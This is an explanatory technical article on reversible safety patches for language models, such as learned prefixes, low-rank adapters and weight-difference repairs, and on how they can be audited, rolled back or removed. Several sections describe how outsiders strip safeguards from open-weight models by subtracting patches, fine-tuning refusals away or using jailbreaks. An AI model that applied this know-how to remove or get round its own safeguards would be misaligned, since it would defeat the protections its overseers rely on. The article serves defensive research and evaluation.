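# Reversible safety patches and tamper resistance in AI models

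## Safety patches, tampering and control of the weights

A safety patch is a small change that a developer makes to a finished AI model to correct a known fault, such as a tendency to insult users or to give instructions for making a weapon. Software companies have for decades released patches to fix security flaws and withdrawn them if they broke something. An AI safety patch that can be removed cleanly is easier to audit, withdraw and correct, but someone who wants the harmful behaviour back may also be able to remove it. Their ability to do so depends mostly on who holds the model's weights.

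The weights are the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, has billions of them, and training adjusts them against examples until the outputs are good. Developers save copies of the weights during training, and each copy is called a checkpoint. Fine-tuning is further training of the finished model on a smaller set of examples, which can give it a new task, tone or rule. Developers commonly use fine-tuning to teach refusal, meaning that the model declines to answer a request. Refusal is one kind of safeguard, which is anything in or around a model meant to prevent harmful use. Some safeguards are separate from the weights, such as a filter that screens each question before it reaches the model.

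A company might run a customer-service chatbot on an outside vendor's model and find that it works well, except that it sometimes swears back at customers who swear at it. The vendor's next major version will fix this, but it is some months away. Arif, Murugesan and colleagues (2025), in *Patching LLMs Like Software*, proposed that the vendor send a patch in the meantime. The patch is a short block of learned numbers that goes in front of every input and steers the model towards the behaviour of a safer one. For Llama-2-7B, a Meta model with about 7 billion weights, the patch adds roughly 200,000 numbers, or 0.003% of the weight count, and leaves the original weights unchanged. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the patch cut toxicity substantially, while a written instruction to generate safe responses barely helped.

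### The patched model as a sum

Arif and colleagues write the patched model as the original model plus the patch, and the same notation serves for patches of other kinds. Let W stand for the original weights and Δ for the change:

patched model = W + Δ

Sometimes Δ is a separate set of weights added to the model, while the original weights stay fixed. The usual example is a small set called an adapter. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) built a safety patch of this kind, which operators can attach or remove without retraining. In other cases, such as ordinary fine-tuning, Δ is spread through the model's weights and is not stored in a separate file.

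A patch is reversible if removing it restores W exactly or nearly. Anyone who has the patched model and Δ can subtract Δ, and anyone who kept a checkpoint of W can load that instead. When the party responsible for the model does either, it is a rollback, an authorised return to an earlier version. Tampering is a change to a model's weights or internal states that weakens its safeguards, on purpose or by accident. Both a rollback and tampering can consist of subtracting Δ. They differ in who did it and with what authority, and nobody can tell that from the resulting weights.

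*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for attacks on downloadable models, uses "tampering" in much this sense. It includes both attackers who set out to destroy a safeguard and developers who wear one down while fine-tuning for a harmless purpose. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word for a different problem, secret interference with a system's development, such as planting hidden code. *TamperBench* counts tampering as successful only if the model's general abilities largely survive. In its main comparison, an attack could lower the model's score on a test of knowledge and reasoning by at most a tenth. Without some such limit, a model that agreed to every request but was too damaged to carry any of them out would count as dangerous.

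Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives tampering while the model stays useful. Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, gave this a formal shape as part of their work on training for tamper resistance. They score a model twice, once for safety (S) and once for capability (C). In the notation above, the defender wants

- C(W + Δ) to be high, so that the patched model is still worth using, and
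- S(attack(W + Δ)) to be high for a broad range of strong attacks within a fixed computing budget.

The capability score serves the same purpose as the condition in *TamperBench*, but from the defender's side. A developer could prevent all misuse by overwriting the weights with random noise, but the model would then be useless. Tamirisa and colleagues give the attacker roughly 1,000 to 5,000 steps of fine-tuning. They assume that nobody will use a large fraction of the computing power that went into the original training, because anyone with that much could train a model without safeguards. Tamper resistance is therefore always relative to a budget and a list of attacks, and saying that a safeguard "is tamper-resistant" doesn't mean much without both.

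### How exactly, and by whom

People discussing whether a patch is reversible tend to merge two questions: how closely removing it restores the earlier model, and who can remove it.

An owner who kept W or Δ can restore the earlier model exactly. An owner who kept neither has to approximate it, but this may be easier than expected. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) studies small edits that swap one stored fact for another, and reports a method that restored the model's original outputs with high accuracy from the edited weights alone. *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) considers an attacker who has several models fine-tuned from the same unpublished original and tries to compute the original from them. These models were fine-tuned with low-rank adapters, which store the change to a large weight matrix as the product of two thin ones. W may therefore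 be recoverable even if a developer has published only patched versions.

Restoring a model's weights is different from restoring its behaviour. In *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026) edited the weights of five models to suppress refusal, which cut the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. They then fine-tuned the models on a general instruction dataset in which only about one example in a thousand was a refusal. Refusal rose to 61% on average, and in one model it returned completely. Yet across all their runs, training had reversed only 0.4% of the edit on average, so the refusals came back through other changes to the weights. A different kind of training, which rewarded answers that a scoring model rated highly, left refusal at 7%. The behaviour that returned in this experiment was a safeguard, whereas the usual worry is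 about losing one. Still, the result means that someone can find Δ intact in the weights and be wrong about what the model will do, and that someone who only wants a behaviour back doesn't need W.

The owner is the party responsible for the model's behaviour, and an outsider is anyone else who can access the model. A safety patch may be easy or hard for each of them to remove, which gives four cases.

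If a safety patch is a detachable adapter included in the model's download, both the owner and an outsider can easily remove it by unloading the same small file. When a model runs only on its provider's servers, the owner can still remove a patch easily, but an outsider will find it hard because they can send the model questions but cannot access its weights.

A safety patch is often hard for the model's owner to reverse and easy for an outsider to remove. Suppose a developer publishes a model with a clumsy patch that causes over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests, and the model won't discuss drug doses with a nurse. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't change the copies people already have, while anyone with a copy can try to remove the patch from it.

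The last case, hard for both the owner and an outsider, arises when a developer filters dangerous material out of the training data. There is then no Δ to subtract. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, calls such filtering uniquely durable because a user cannot reactivate a capability that the model never learned. The owner, however, may also find it hard to correct a filtering mistake. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that a mistake may only show at the end of a long training run, and that fixing it may require training again from scratch. An outsider can still give the filtered model the missing information at the moment of use, in a document or a search result, and Tse and colleagues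 acknowledge that filtering does not stop the model from using it.

### Who holds the weights

Three of those four examples depend on where the weights are. Bengio and colleagues describe a range of access, from models that no outsider can use, through chatbots and programming interfaces, to models published in full with their data and code. For patches, the important distinction is between a hosted model, whose weights stay on the provider's servers while others use it over a network, and an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, run and change.

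The provider of a hosted model can add or withdraw a patch for all users at once, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists other steps a host can take after release: monitoring use, limiting request rates, investigating abuse, cutting off an account, or discontinuing the model. Hosting does not prevent all tampering, because some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model through a programming interface. Tse and colleagues note that customers can override safeguards this way without holding the weights. Thieves could also take the weights, which would leave the owner with the risks of an open release and possibly none of the mitigations, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

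Once someone has downloaded an open-weight model, the developer loses all of these powers over that copy. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it acknowledged in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that determined attackers could fine-tune them to get past refusals, and that it would then have no way to add mitigations or revoke access. Safeguards outside the weights give the least protection, because the user decides whether to run them. A developer can publish a good input filter alongside the model, but Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable. The only other protection is in the weights themselves, and the user can change those as well.

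The developer also cannot take the release back. In April 2024 Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM 2 and deleted it within hours because they had missed a required test for toxic output, as 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* recounts. By then people had downloaded it, and they put it back up on GitHub and Hugging Face, two of the main sites for sharing code and models, as Android Authority's *Microsoft's oops moment* describes. The larger of OpenAI's two open models had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face alone when Casper and colleagues wrote. A developer can still publish a patched version, but the patch protects only the users who choose to install it. An outsider who prefers the unpatched model can keep using the old file, with no patch to remove.

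Many users of open-weight models don't want to remove safeguards, or lack the skill. Bengio and colleagues think that taking a model off the main hosting sites deters casual misusers, and the largest open-weight models need expensive hardware to run or fine-tune. But one capable person can strip a model's safeguards and publish the result for everyone else to use. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on the site in July 2026 with labels indicating that someone had removed their safeguards.

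### Where the tradeoff bites

A good safety patch is easy for the owner to remove, but its effect is hard for even the most capable interested outsider to remove. The sum W + Δ allows for both, but only if the owner has something the outsider lacks. For a hosted model, this is control of the server.

The tradeoff arises when a model's owner and an outsider would use the same operation, with the same effort, to remove a patch. A hospital that downloads a patched model and finds that it refuses questions about treating overdoses has exactly the same file as someone who downloaded it for worse reasons. If either of them can detach the patch in a minute, any change that makes this harder for one makes it harder for the other. The original developer is better placed because it presumably kept the checkpoint from before the patch and can go back to W on its own machines, however hard the published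 patch is to remove. A patch that resists removal therefore mainly burdens people downstream who want to correct their own copies.

An outsider who wants to undo a patch can use the easiest method available, which may not be the one the owner would use. If a modest amount of fine-tuning brings back the harmful behaviour whatever form the patch takes, a developer who fuses Δ into the weights and discards the record loses a clean rollback and gains very little protection. That seems to be the normal situation at present. Hossain and colleagues found at least one highly effective attack on every one of the 21 open-weight models in their main comparison, including five with defences designed to resist such attacks. For models like these, making a patch easy to detach probably adds little to the existing risk.

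## How a removable safety patch works

How easily someone can detach a patch depends on what Δ is and where it enters the model's computation. A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which multiplies them by several large matrices of weights. The last layer's output gives a probability for every possible next token. A developer can therefore patch the vectors at the start, the vectors partway through, or the matrices.

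### Where the patch goes

A learned prefix, such as the patch that Arif and colleagues built, is a set of vectors that the model processes like the opening words of the input. The vectors needn't correspond to real words, because training sets their numbers directly. The developer stores only these vectors and can remove the patch by running the model without them.

A low-rank adapter acts on the weight matrices. For a matrix W with d rows and d columns, *LoRA* (2021), the paper that introduced the method, gives the patched matrix as

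W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and d columns, and the rank r is much smaller than d. B and A hold dr numbers each, so the adapter stores 2dr numbers, while an unrestricted change to the matrix would take d². With d = 4,096 and r = 16, that is 131,072 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The saving comes at the cost of flexibility, since BA can change the matrix in at most r independent directions.

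How an operator removes a low-rank adapter depends on how they run it. If B and A stay in their own file, the software computes Wx + BAx for each vector x that reaches the matrix, and the operator removes the adapter by leaving out the second term. Operators often merge the adapter instead, computing W + BA once and saving the result as an ordinary matrix. To remove a merged adapter, they subtract BA. Han and Takahashi's Safety Direction Adapter belongs to the wider family of adapters.

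A steering vector changes a model's internal states partway through its computation. The developer looks for a direction in those states that is associated with a behaviour, often by comparing the states that contrasting examples produce. The software then adds a vector in that direction while the model runs. The patch consists of that vector and a number for its strength, and the operator removes the patch by no longer adding the vector. Arif and colleagues object that steering requires access to the model's internal states and can have side effects throughout the model. However, they were arguing for a rival method, and their experiments compare that method only with low-rank adapters and written instructions.

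The bulkiest form is a vector of weight differences. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe the usual recipe, which a provider applies to models that have lost some of their safety training. The provider makes a deliberately unsafe copy of its own model and subtracts the copy's weights from the original's:

Δ = W_original − W_unsafe

The difference Δ points from unsafe towards safe. The provider adds λΔ to the damaged model, where the number λ sets the strength of the repair. Δ has one entry for every weight that differs, so it can be as large as the model itself. To remove the patch, the provider subtracts λΔ, so it has to record λ as well as Δ.

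In all these cases, the developer adds the patch to a finished model. A few newer designs instead build in a removable module during the original training.

### What subtraction can undo

A 2-by-2 matrix is enough to show why the form of the change matters. Let

W = [2 1; 0 3]

with a semicolon between the rows, and take a rank-1 adapter in which B is the column (1, 2) and A is the row (1, −1). Then

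BA = [1 −1; 2 −2] and W + BA = [3 0; 2 1].

Every entry has changed, but subtracting BA gives back [2 1; 0 3] exactly. (At this size the adapter saves no space, because 2dr and d² are both 4.)

Now suppose that the developer patches the model with a projection, which deletes whatever part of the matrix lies in an unwanted direction. Multiplying W on the left by [1 0; 0 0] keeps the top row and deletes the bottom one:

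[2 1; 0 3] becomes [2 1; 0 0].

The matrix [2 1; 5 7] would have become [2 1; 0 0] too. Someone who has only the patched matrix can't tell which original it came from, even if they know exactly which projection the developer used. Overwriting the bottom row with new values, say [4 4], causes the same problem. The owner can only be sure of restoring the original by keeping a record of the deleted part, here [0 0; 0 3], and adding it back. Without that record, the owner may still be able to estimate the missing values from regularities in the rest of the model, much as researchers have done with overwritten facts.

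In the repair methods that Li, He and colleagues call projection-based, the provider passes a customer's fine-tuning changes through a projection to filter out the harmful part. If the provider later finds that the projection also removed something useful, it has to go back to a saved copy of the customer's model.

### Merging and rounding

The subtraction above was exact because it used whole numbers. Computers store weights with limited precision, and operators increasingly use formats with very few digits to save memory. Merging an adapter therefore involves rounding W + BA to the nearest values the format can hold.

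The rounding often removes the patch. In *Fix How It Acts, Not How It Thinks*, Sandha, Bansal and Sundararajan (2026) measured the loss for an adapter that improves the coding of a 120-billion-weight NVIDIA model. In BF16, a common 16-bit format, a change must be about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight's size to survive rounding. The typical change in their adapter was far smaller, and only 2.6% of the weights changed. The merge lost 66% of the adapter's total size, measured as the length of the vector of changes. In a release of the same model that mixes 8-bit and 4-bit formats, it lost 93%, and the 4-bit weights did not change at all.

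The same arithmetic would also apply to a small safety patch, so a vendor could test an adapter, merge it, and ship a model that is mostly unpatched. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (2026) reports how often merging changed behaviour for adapters trained to stop models from following cues in a prompt. Under a criterion set in advance, a merged model counted as equivalent if it gave the same answer on at least 99% of 3,406 test prompts and its headline scores barely moved. Only 3 of 51 merged models passed. Agreement ranged from 92% to 99%, so most of the differences were small, but a safety test run on the separate adapter does not strictly test the merged model.

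Sandha and colleagues' solution is to round the weights at every training step, so that training optimises the part of the change that will survive rounding. Another solution is to keep the adapter separate instead of merging it into the model's weights. *The Other Half of the Memory Wall* (2026) describes a system that keeps a 42 MB adapter in its own file because rounding to 4 bits would have erased most of its effect. The separate file had no measurable effect on how fast that system generated text, though other systems do become slower when the adapter is kept separate.

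Subtracting BA from a merged model may not restore W exactly, because the formats used to store weights round the merged values. If a format's steps were evenly spaced and the owner kept BA at full precision, subtracting BA and rounding again would return the original value, because the first rounding was off by less than half a step. But the steps in these formats get wider as numbers get larger. For example, if a format keeps three significant digits and the patch adds 0.047 to a weight of 9.98, the sum is 10.027, which the format stores as 10.0. Subtracting 0.047 gives 9.953, which rounds to 9.95 instead of the original 9.98. For small patches this should affect only a few weights, but the restored model is then nearly W and not exactly W.

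In 4-bit formats the loss is more serious. These formats store each weight as a 4-bit code multiplied by a scale shared across a block of weights, and an ordinary merge recalculates the codes. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scale-QLoRA*, found that such a merge altered about 7% of the bytes that hold the codes in an 8-billion-weight model. Different original codes can become the same new code, so the original can't be recovered from the merged file alone. Their method leaves the codes alone and adjusts only the scales. Subtracting the recorded adjustment restored the original 6 GB file byte for byte. When they instead subtracted the adjustment before rounding, 0.61% of the scale bytes came out wrong, so the owner has to record the change actually applied. They also point out that an owner can avoid this problem by keeping the original checkpoint and the adapter.

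### A prefix as a vendor's patch

The prefix that Arif and colleagues built has no rounding problem, because it never changes the weights. They give three reasons why a vendor might send out a patch instead of the safer model it imitates, which they call the reference model. The vendor may maintain many models of different sizes and families and want to fix them all from one reference. Its customers may run the model on devices with slow connections, where a patch of under 5 MB is much easier to deliver than a 13 GB model. Or the reference may belong to someone else and be available only over a network. The method needs only text from the reference model.

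The patch consists of 50 vectors, each with 4,096 numbers, the same length as Llama-2-7B's representation of a token. The patch therefore has 50 × 4,096 = 204,800 numbers, which is 0.003% of the model's roughly 6.7 billion weights, the figure in the paper's abstract.

Training has two stages, and in both of them only the prefix P changes. The vectors start out as copies of those for a short written instruction to be safe, which worked much better than starting from random numbers. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the reference model answers each prompt x, and training adjusts P so that the patched model becomes more likely to produce the same answer y, token by token:

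loss = −Σ log p(yₜ | P, x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here p is the probability the model assigns to the next token, given the prefix, the prompt and the answer so far. The loss is small when the patched model assigns high probability to the reference model's answer.

The second stage, direct preference optimisation, uses pairs of answers to the same prompt: a safe one, s, from the reference model and an unsafe one, u, from the unpatched model. The loss for each pair is

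loss = −log σ( β [ log p₊(s)/p(s) − log p₊(u)/p(u) ] )

where p₊ is the probability under the patched model, p is the probability under the unpatched one, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant, set to 0.1. The loss falls when the patch raises the probability of the safe answer by a larger factor than that of the unsafe one. Arif and colleagues kept only pairs with a clear difference in safety. In their toxicity tests, the first stage alone gave fluent text that was nearly as toxic as before, and the second stage alone cut toxicity but damaged the writing.

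They tested patches meant to fix three faults. For toxicity, each model wrote 25 continuations of each prompt in a set known to provoke toxic text, and a prompt counted as a failure if any continuation was toxic. For gender bias, they measured the share of sentences about people at work that contained a gendered word such as "he" or "she". For harmful requests, they first fine-tuned the models to be more compliant and then measured the attack success rate, the share of 320 harmful requests that the model answered.

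| Fault (% of failures) | Model | No patch | Written instruction | Patch | Safer reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic text | Llama-2-7B | 99.2 | 83.1 | 12.5 | 46.7 |
| Toxic text | Llama-3-8B | 98.3 | 89.1 | 45.8 | 35.8 |
| Toxic text | Aya-23-8B | 96.7 | 90.3 | 12.5 | 16.7 |
| Gendered words | Llama-2-7B | 29 | 28 | 1 | 0 |
| Gendered words | Vicuna-7B | 31 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| Gendered words | Vicuna-13B | 33 | 32 | 0 | 0 |
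| Harmful requests answered | Gemma2-9B | 68.0 | 40.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful requests answered | Mistral-7B | 70.0 | 57.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful requests answered | Llama-3-8B | 68.0 | 28.1 | 0 | 0 |

These effects are large for such a small patch, and the toxicity patches also worked on a second set of prompts that they had not been trained for. The reference model doesn't have to be a version of the patched model. The patch for Llama-2 worked better when the safe answers came from Aya-23 or Llama-3 than when they came from Llama-2's own safer version.

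As a side effect, the toxicity patch lowered the two Llama models' scores on a broad test of knowledge by less than one percentage point, but Aya-23's score fell from 49.4% to 44.0%. The bias patch stopped Vicuna-13B from writing gendered words, yet a second measure, of how unevenly the model weighs male and female words before choosing one, only moved from 0.45 to 0.43. The bias patch may also make the text generic. The paper gives two sample outputs for it, one from a prompt about a friend who likes the colour grey and one from a prompt about a friend who likes collecting. The patched model continues both with nearly the same sentences about someone "very social and outgoing".

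The perfect scores on harmful requests need careful interpretation, because a model that refused everything would also score 0%. Arif and colleagues report no knowledge test or measure of over-refusal for this patch. They do report perplexity, which measures how unpredictable a text is to another language model. Lower perplexity usually means more fluent text. It rose from about 2 to about 9 in all three models, but this may only reflect the switch from answers to refusals, since the reference models scored the same as the patched ones to four decimal places. A vendor can't tell from perplexity whether the patched model still helps with ordinary requests.

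Arif and colleagues also trained two low-rank adapters, the natural alternative to a prefix, on the same toxicity data. A rank-16 adapter with 40 million parameters cut toxicity by 73%, compared with 69% for the prefix, but it slowed the model by 24%, compared with 2.5% for the prefix. A rank-1 adapter with 2.5 million parameters matched the prefix's 69% but still slowed the model by 22.5%. Merging an adapter into the model's weights would remove the delay but risk the rounding losses described above. The prefix therefore seems better for a quick fix, while the larger adapter is somewhat better if only toxicity reduction matters.

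Arif and colleagues list easy rollback among the advantages of their patch, but they report no experiment in which they detached it and checked the result, or in which a customer deliberately tried to get rid of it. The design guarantees an exact rollback because the weights never change. It also allows a customer who runs the model locally to leave the 50 vectors out. They did test three kinds of jailbreak, which are prompts written to get around a refusal. The jailbreaks succeeded every time on the unpatched models and never on the patched ones. This is good evidence about people who can only send text to the model, but it doesn't apply to people who control what goes in front of that text.

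### Several patches at once

Vendors will want to patch more than one fault. Arif and colleagues tested two patches on Llama-2-7B, the first for toxicity and the second for gender bias. The toxicity prefix alone left a toxic rate of 43% in this experiment, worse than in their main results. They then froze that prefix, trained a second one for bias behind it, and ran the model with both. Although half of the second prefix's training examples came from the toxicity task, to protect the earlier fix, the toxic rate rose to 83%. Training a single prefix on both faults in turn did better, at 58%. Averaging two separately trained prefixes gave 100%, no better than having no patch.

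Adding a prefix for a third fault made things worse. The stack of three prefixes scored 100% for safety on harmful requests, but its toxic rate was 93%. Judging by these numbers, each new patch largely undid the toxicity fix. The paper's conclusion nonetheless calls joining prefixes end to end a simple way to combine them.

They did not test removing one patch from a stack, but the way they trained the prefixes suggests what would happen. Removing the bias prefix, which they added last, would return the model to the toxicity prefix alone, which the vendor has already tested. Removing the toxicity prefix would leave the bias prefix in a setting that never occurred during its training, and the vendor would not know how it behaves there without testing it. In the version with a single prefix for both faults, the vendor could not remove either fix separately and would need a copy saved before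 the bias training to undo that training.

Patches to the weights look easier, because the order of addition doesn't matter:

(W + Δ₁ + Δ₂) − Δ₁ = W + Δ₂

Even when removing a patch leaves the correct weights, the model may not behave as intended. Suppose a model refuses a request when an internal score reaches 5. The first patch raises the score for a certain kind of request from 0 to 3. The developer finds this insufficient and trains a second patch on top that adds 2. If the vendor later withdraws the first patch because of an unrelated side effect, the score drops to 2 and the model answers those requests again, even though the second patch is still in place.

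Developers can reduce this dependence by training each patch to do nothing outside its own area. *Palette* (2026), a framework for relaxing refusals for authorised users in chosen subjects, trains each adapter to leave the model's internal states unchanged on other subjects. Developers can then combine the adapters by adding them together, and removing one should have very little effect on the others.

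Other people may also have built on a patch that its vendor wants to withdraw, for example by fine-tuning the patched model or training adapters for it. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems that keep updating themselves, treats removing an adapter as only a limited rollback until someone has tested anything built on it.

### Repairing a model after fine-tuning

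Arif and colleagues trained each patch for one fixed model. A company that lets customers fine-tune its hosted model has a harder problem, because every customer's version is different and some will no longer refuse harmful requests. It can add a vector of weight differences to each version, but it has to choose how strongly to apply it, a setting called λ. Li, He and colleagues tested one such method on two models, one fine-tuned on harmful examples and the other on summarising conversations. Increasing λ raised the first model's share of safe responses from 10.5% to 74.4%, but the second model's summarisation score fell from 50.4% to 6.3%.

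Their alternative, TRACE, produces one low-rank adapter that the company can add at full strength to every customer's version. The company trains it in advance by alternating between two steps:

1. With the patch switched off, it fine-tunes its own copy of the model a little on harmful examples and ordinary tasks, which imitates what a customer might do.
2. It then freezes the model, switches the patch on, and trains only the patch, so that the combination refuses harmful requests and still does the ordinary tasks.

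As the steps repeat, the underlying model gets less safe, and the patch has to work at every stage of the damage. One 8-billion-weight model gave safe responses 16% of the time with a patch trained only on the undamaged model, 9% with a patch trained only on the final, most damaged state, and 100% with the full method. Leaving ordinary tasks out of either step made the model repeat the same few tokens.

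Li, He and colleagues tested TRACE on two models, with 8 and 9 billion weights. After fine-tuning on purely harmful data, the models responded safely to between 2% and 18% of harmful requests. With the patch, they responded safely to 100% in all six combinations of model and dataset. When the customer's data mixed harmful examples with a real task, the patched models responded safely to at least 94% of harmful requests, and their accuracy on the task stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the unpatched models' accuracy. Preparing the patch took about 20 minutes of computing, and adding it to a customer's model took less than half a second.

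Training used the same one-sentence refusal for every harmful example. The tests covered clearly harmful requests and clearly harmless tasks, and Li, He and colleagues leave over-refusal in borderline cases to future work. They also leave out customers who adapt to the patch, for instance by submitting many fine-tuning jobs to find one that defeats it.

Subtracting a TRACE patch has a different result from subtracting a vendor's prefix. With TRACE, the W in the sum is the customer's fine-tuned model, so an exact removal restores a model that may answer almost any harmful request. To get a safe model without the patch, the company has to return to its checkpoint from before the fine-tuning, and the customer loses the training for the new task. The company uses the same patch for every customer, so anyone who obtained the patch and a customer's deployed weights could remove the patch from that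 customer's model. Li, He and colleagues assume that the patch and the weights never leave the company's servers.

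## Using removal to audit, roll back and correct a patch

A company that can detach a patch can run the same model with and without it to see what the patch does. If the patch turns out to be harmful, the company can withdraw it. If only part of the patch is wrong, the company can often replace it with a corrected version.

### Running the model with and without the patch

For any test score S, the effect of a patch is

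effect = S(W + Δ) − S(W)

If both runs use the same prompts and settings, any consistent difference between them comes from Δ. An owner who merged the patch into the weights needs the old checkpoint to make this comparison. Keeping the patch in a separate file also makes it easier to track what is running. The owner can store every version with a note of its strength and the matrices it changes, and an auditor can confirm that the file under test is the one in use. The auditor can learn very little about behaviour from the numbers in the file, so they still have to run the model.

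Han and Takahashi, of Japan's National Institute of Information and Communications Technology, ran an audit of this kind on 24 models. They were thinking of organisations that download a fine-tuned model from a public site without knowing how its maker trained it. Fine-tuning may have weakened the original model's refusals, and repeating the safety training for every download is expensive. Their Safety Direction Adapter is a single patch for each base model, meant to work on every model fine-tuned from that base.

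To build it, they ran the base model on harmful and harmless prompts, averaged its internal states for each kind, and subtracted one average from the other. Scaled to length 1, the result is a direction v that separates the two kinds of prompt inside the model. The patch for a weight matrix W is

Δ = λ v (vᵀW)

where vᵀW picks out the part of the matrix's output that lies along v, and λ sets the strength. If λ were 0.5, that part would become half as large again, and everything at right angles to v would stay the same. Δ is a column multiplied by a row, so it is a low-rank adapter of rank 1. It needs no training. For the smallest models, finding the direction took one to two minutes on a single graphics processor.

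Han and Takahashi drew on 15 public tests with 12,538 prompts in total, used about 60% of the prompts to find the direction, and kept the rest for scoring. Each model got four scores from 0 to 100, with higher always better:

- Safety is the share of harmful requests that the model does not comply with.
- Cyber is the same for requests to help with hacking.
- Excess is the share of harmless but alarming-sounding requests that the model answers, so over-refusal lowers it.
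- General is accuracy on questions of knowledge and reasoning.

The main study covered 14 small checkpoints, nine from Meta's Llama-3.2-1B family and five from Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B family. Two more groups of five came from larger models with 8 and 27 billion weights. Each group includes one official base model as the reference, and the table gives the average change the patch made to the others. Some of these models were ordinary coding or instruction models, and others no longer refused requests because someone had deliberately removed that behavior.

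| Group | Safety | Cyber | Excess | General | Mean of the four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B (8 models) | +8.5 | +2.9 | −2.1 | 0.0 | +2.3 |
| Qwen 1.7B (4 models) | +3.5 | +9.0 | −1.9 | +0.7 | +2.8 |
| Llama 8B (4 models) | +1.3 | +3.9 | −4.4 | +1.6 | +0.6 |
| Qwen 27B (4 models) | +5.6 | +3.1 | −7.6 | −2.5 | −0.4 |

Before patching, the small Llama models scored on average 4.9 points below the official base model on safety, and the patch more than repaired this loss by adding 8.5 points. It closed only about half of the gap in the four-score mean, mostly because it didn't improve general ability. At 27 billion weights, the patched models were safer but also refused many more harmless requests, and their four-score mean fell slightly. Someone who looked only at the first two columns would have approved the patch for all four groups.

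The zero for general ability in the first row is weak evidence that the patch is harmless. The official Llama base scored only 16.9 out of 100 on those tests, so the small models had little ability to lose. The larger models provide better evidence, and their results were mixed.

Results also varied a lot between models. Three of the eight small Llama models got worse overall. A coding model lost 2.0 points, an instruction-following model called Vikhr lost 1.8, and a cybersecurity model called CyberXP lost 1.1. Across all four groups, 7 of the 20 models had a lower mean after patching. Vikhr and CyberXP had scored higher than Meta's base model before patching, so the patch had little to repair. The model that gained the most, 6.5 points, had fallen 14.3 points below the base.

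Han and Takahashi tried to predict these results without running 15 tests on every model by checking how far fine-tuning had turned each model's refusal direction away from the base's. This didn't help much. The model whose direction had turned furthest gained the most from the patch, but the coding model's direction had also turned a long way, and it lost the most of the small Llama models. Vikhr's direction had barely moved, and Vikhr lost too. Safety notes on a model's download page were also a poor guide. They therefore want operators in high-stakes settings to score each model with and without the patch before releasing the model, and they treat a patch that hasn't been tested this way as a stopgap.

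They also ran two rival patches on the small Llama models. RESTA, which adds a vector of weight differences, raised the four-score mean by the same 2.3 points, with a smaller safety gain (5.9) but slightly less over-refusal than before. SafetyLock, which steers the model's internal states, gained 5.8 points on safety, almost the same as RESTA, but lost 13.8 on over-refusal, so the mean fell by 2.4.

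### Disagreement among the judges

Three language models judged each answer in this study, and the majority decided the label. All three agreed on only 22.4% of the 275,966 answers from patched models. Each judge chose between two labels, such as refusal or compliance, so judges picking by coin toss would all agree 25% of the time. The judges may not have been guessing, since judges who lean in opposite directions also disagree often, but the scores depend on which models do the judging.

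Han and Takahashi checked this by scoring the same answers with one judge at a time, leaving out a few of the small models. The largest judge's scores showed a safety gain of 12.1 points for the small Llama group. The other two judges' scores each showed a change of −0.1, which would mean the patch had no effect on safety. Whether over-refusal got worse in the 27-billion-weight models also depends on the judge. It worsened by 3.6 and 10.8 points on two judges' scores but improved slightly on the largest judge's. All three judges' scores showed a safety gain in that group, ranging from 1.2 to 7.0 points.

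Some individual labels are hard to defend. One answer that began by apologising and declining to help was labelled a successful attack. In another case the label changed from compliance to refusal after patching, although both answers opened by agreeing that what the user asked about was theoretically possible. A fourth AI judge, added as a check, matched the majority on 95% of multiple-choice answers but on only 53% of answers in a hacking test. Han and Takahashi say that their figures show the direction of a change but not its exact size. Single judges disagree even about the direction, so that claim may be slightly too strong for the small Llama group.

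An operator can't be very confident either way on this evidence, which makes the ability to withdraw the patch more valuable. The operator can also withdraw it from some models and keep it on others. Removing it from the three small Llama models that got worse would raise the average gain across all eight from 2.3 to about 2.9 points. Removing it from the models that got worse in the 27-billion-weight group would turn an average loss of 0.4 into a gain of about 0.9. These figures somewhat overstate the benefit, because they come from the same test results used to choose the models.

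### Side effects close to the repair

A patch can also do damage that broad tests miss, because the damage is concentrated around the fault the patch was meant to fix. Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues (2026) built a test for this in *PatchBench*. They gave 15,314 harmful prompts to each of eight open-weight models, then used an automated filter, a ranking and a manual check to find the clearest cases of real harmful help among the 122,512 answers. They kept 50 failures per model, 400 in all. Prompts that a model already refuses are no use here because there is nothing to repair.

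They generated 29 similar prompts for each failure. Nineteen are harmful variants, such as paraphrases, translations and misspellings. Five are harmless questions with the same structure as the original, and five are harmless questions that reuse its alarming words. The first score is the percentage of harmful prompts, including the original, that the patched model refuses. The second is the percentage of harmless prompts that it still answers. A patch that taught the model to refuse everything would score 100 on the first and 0 on the second.

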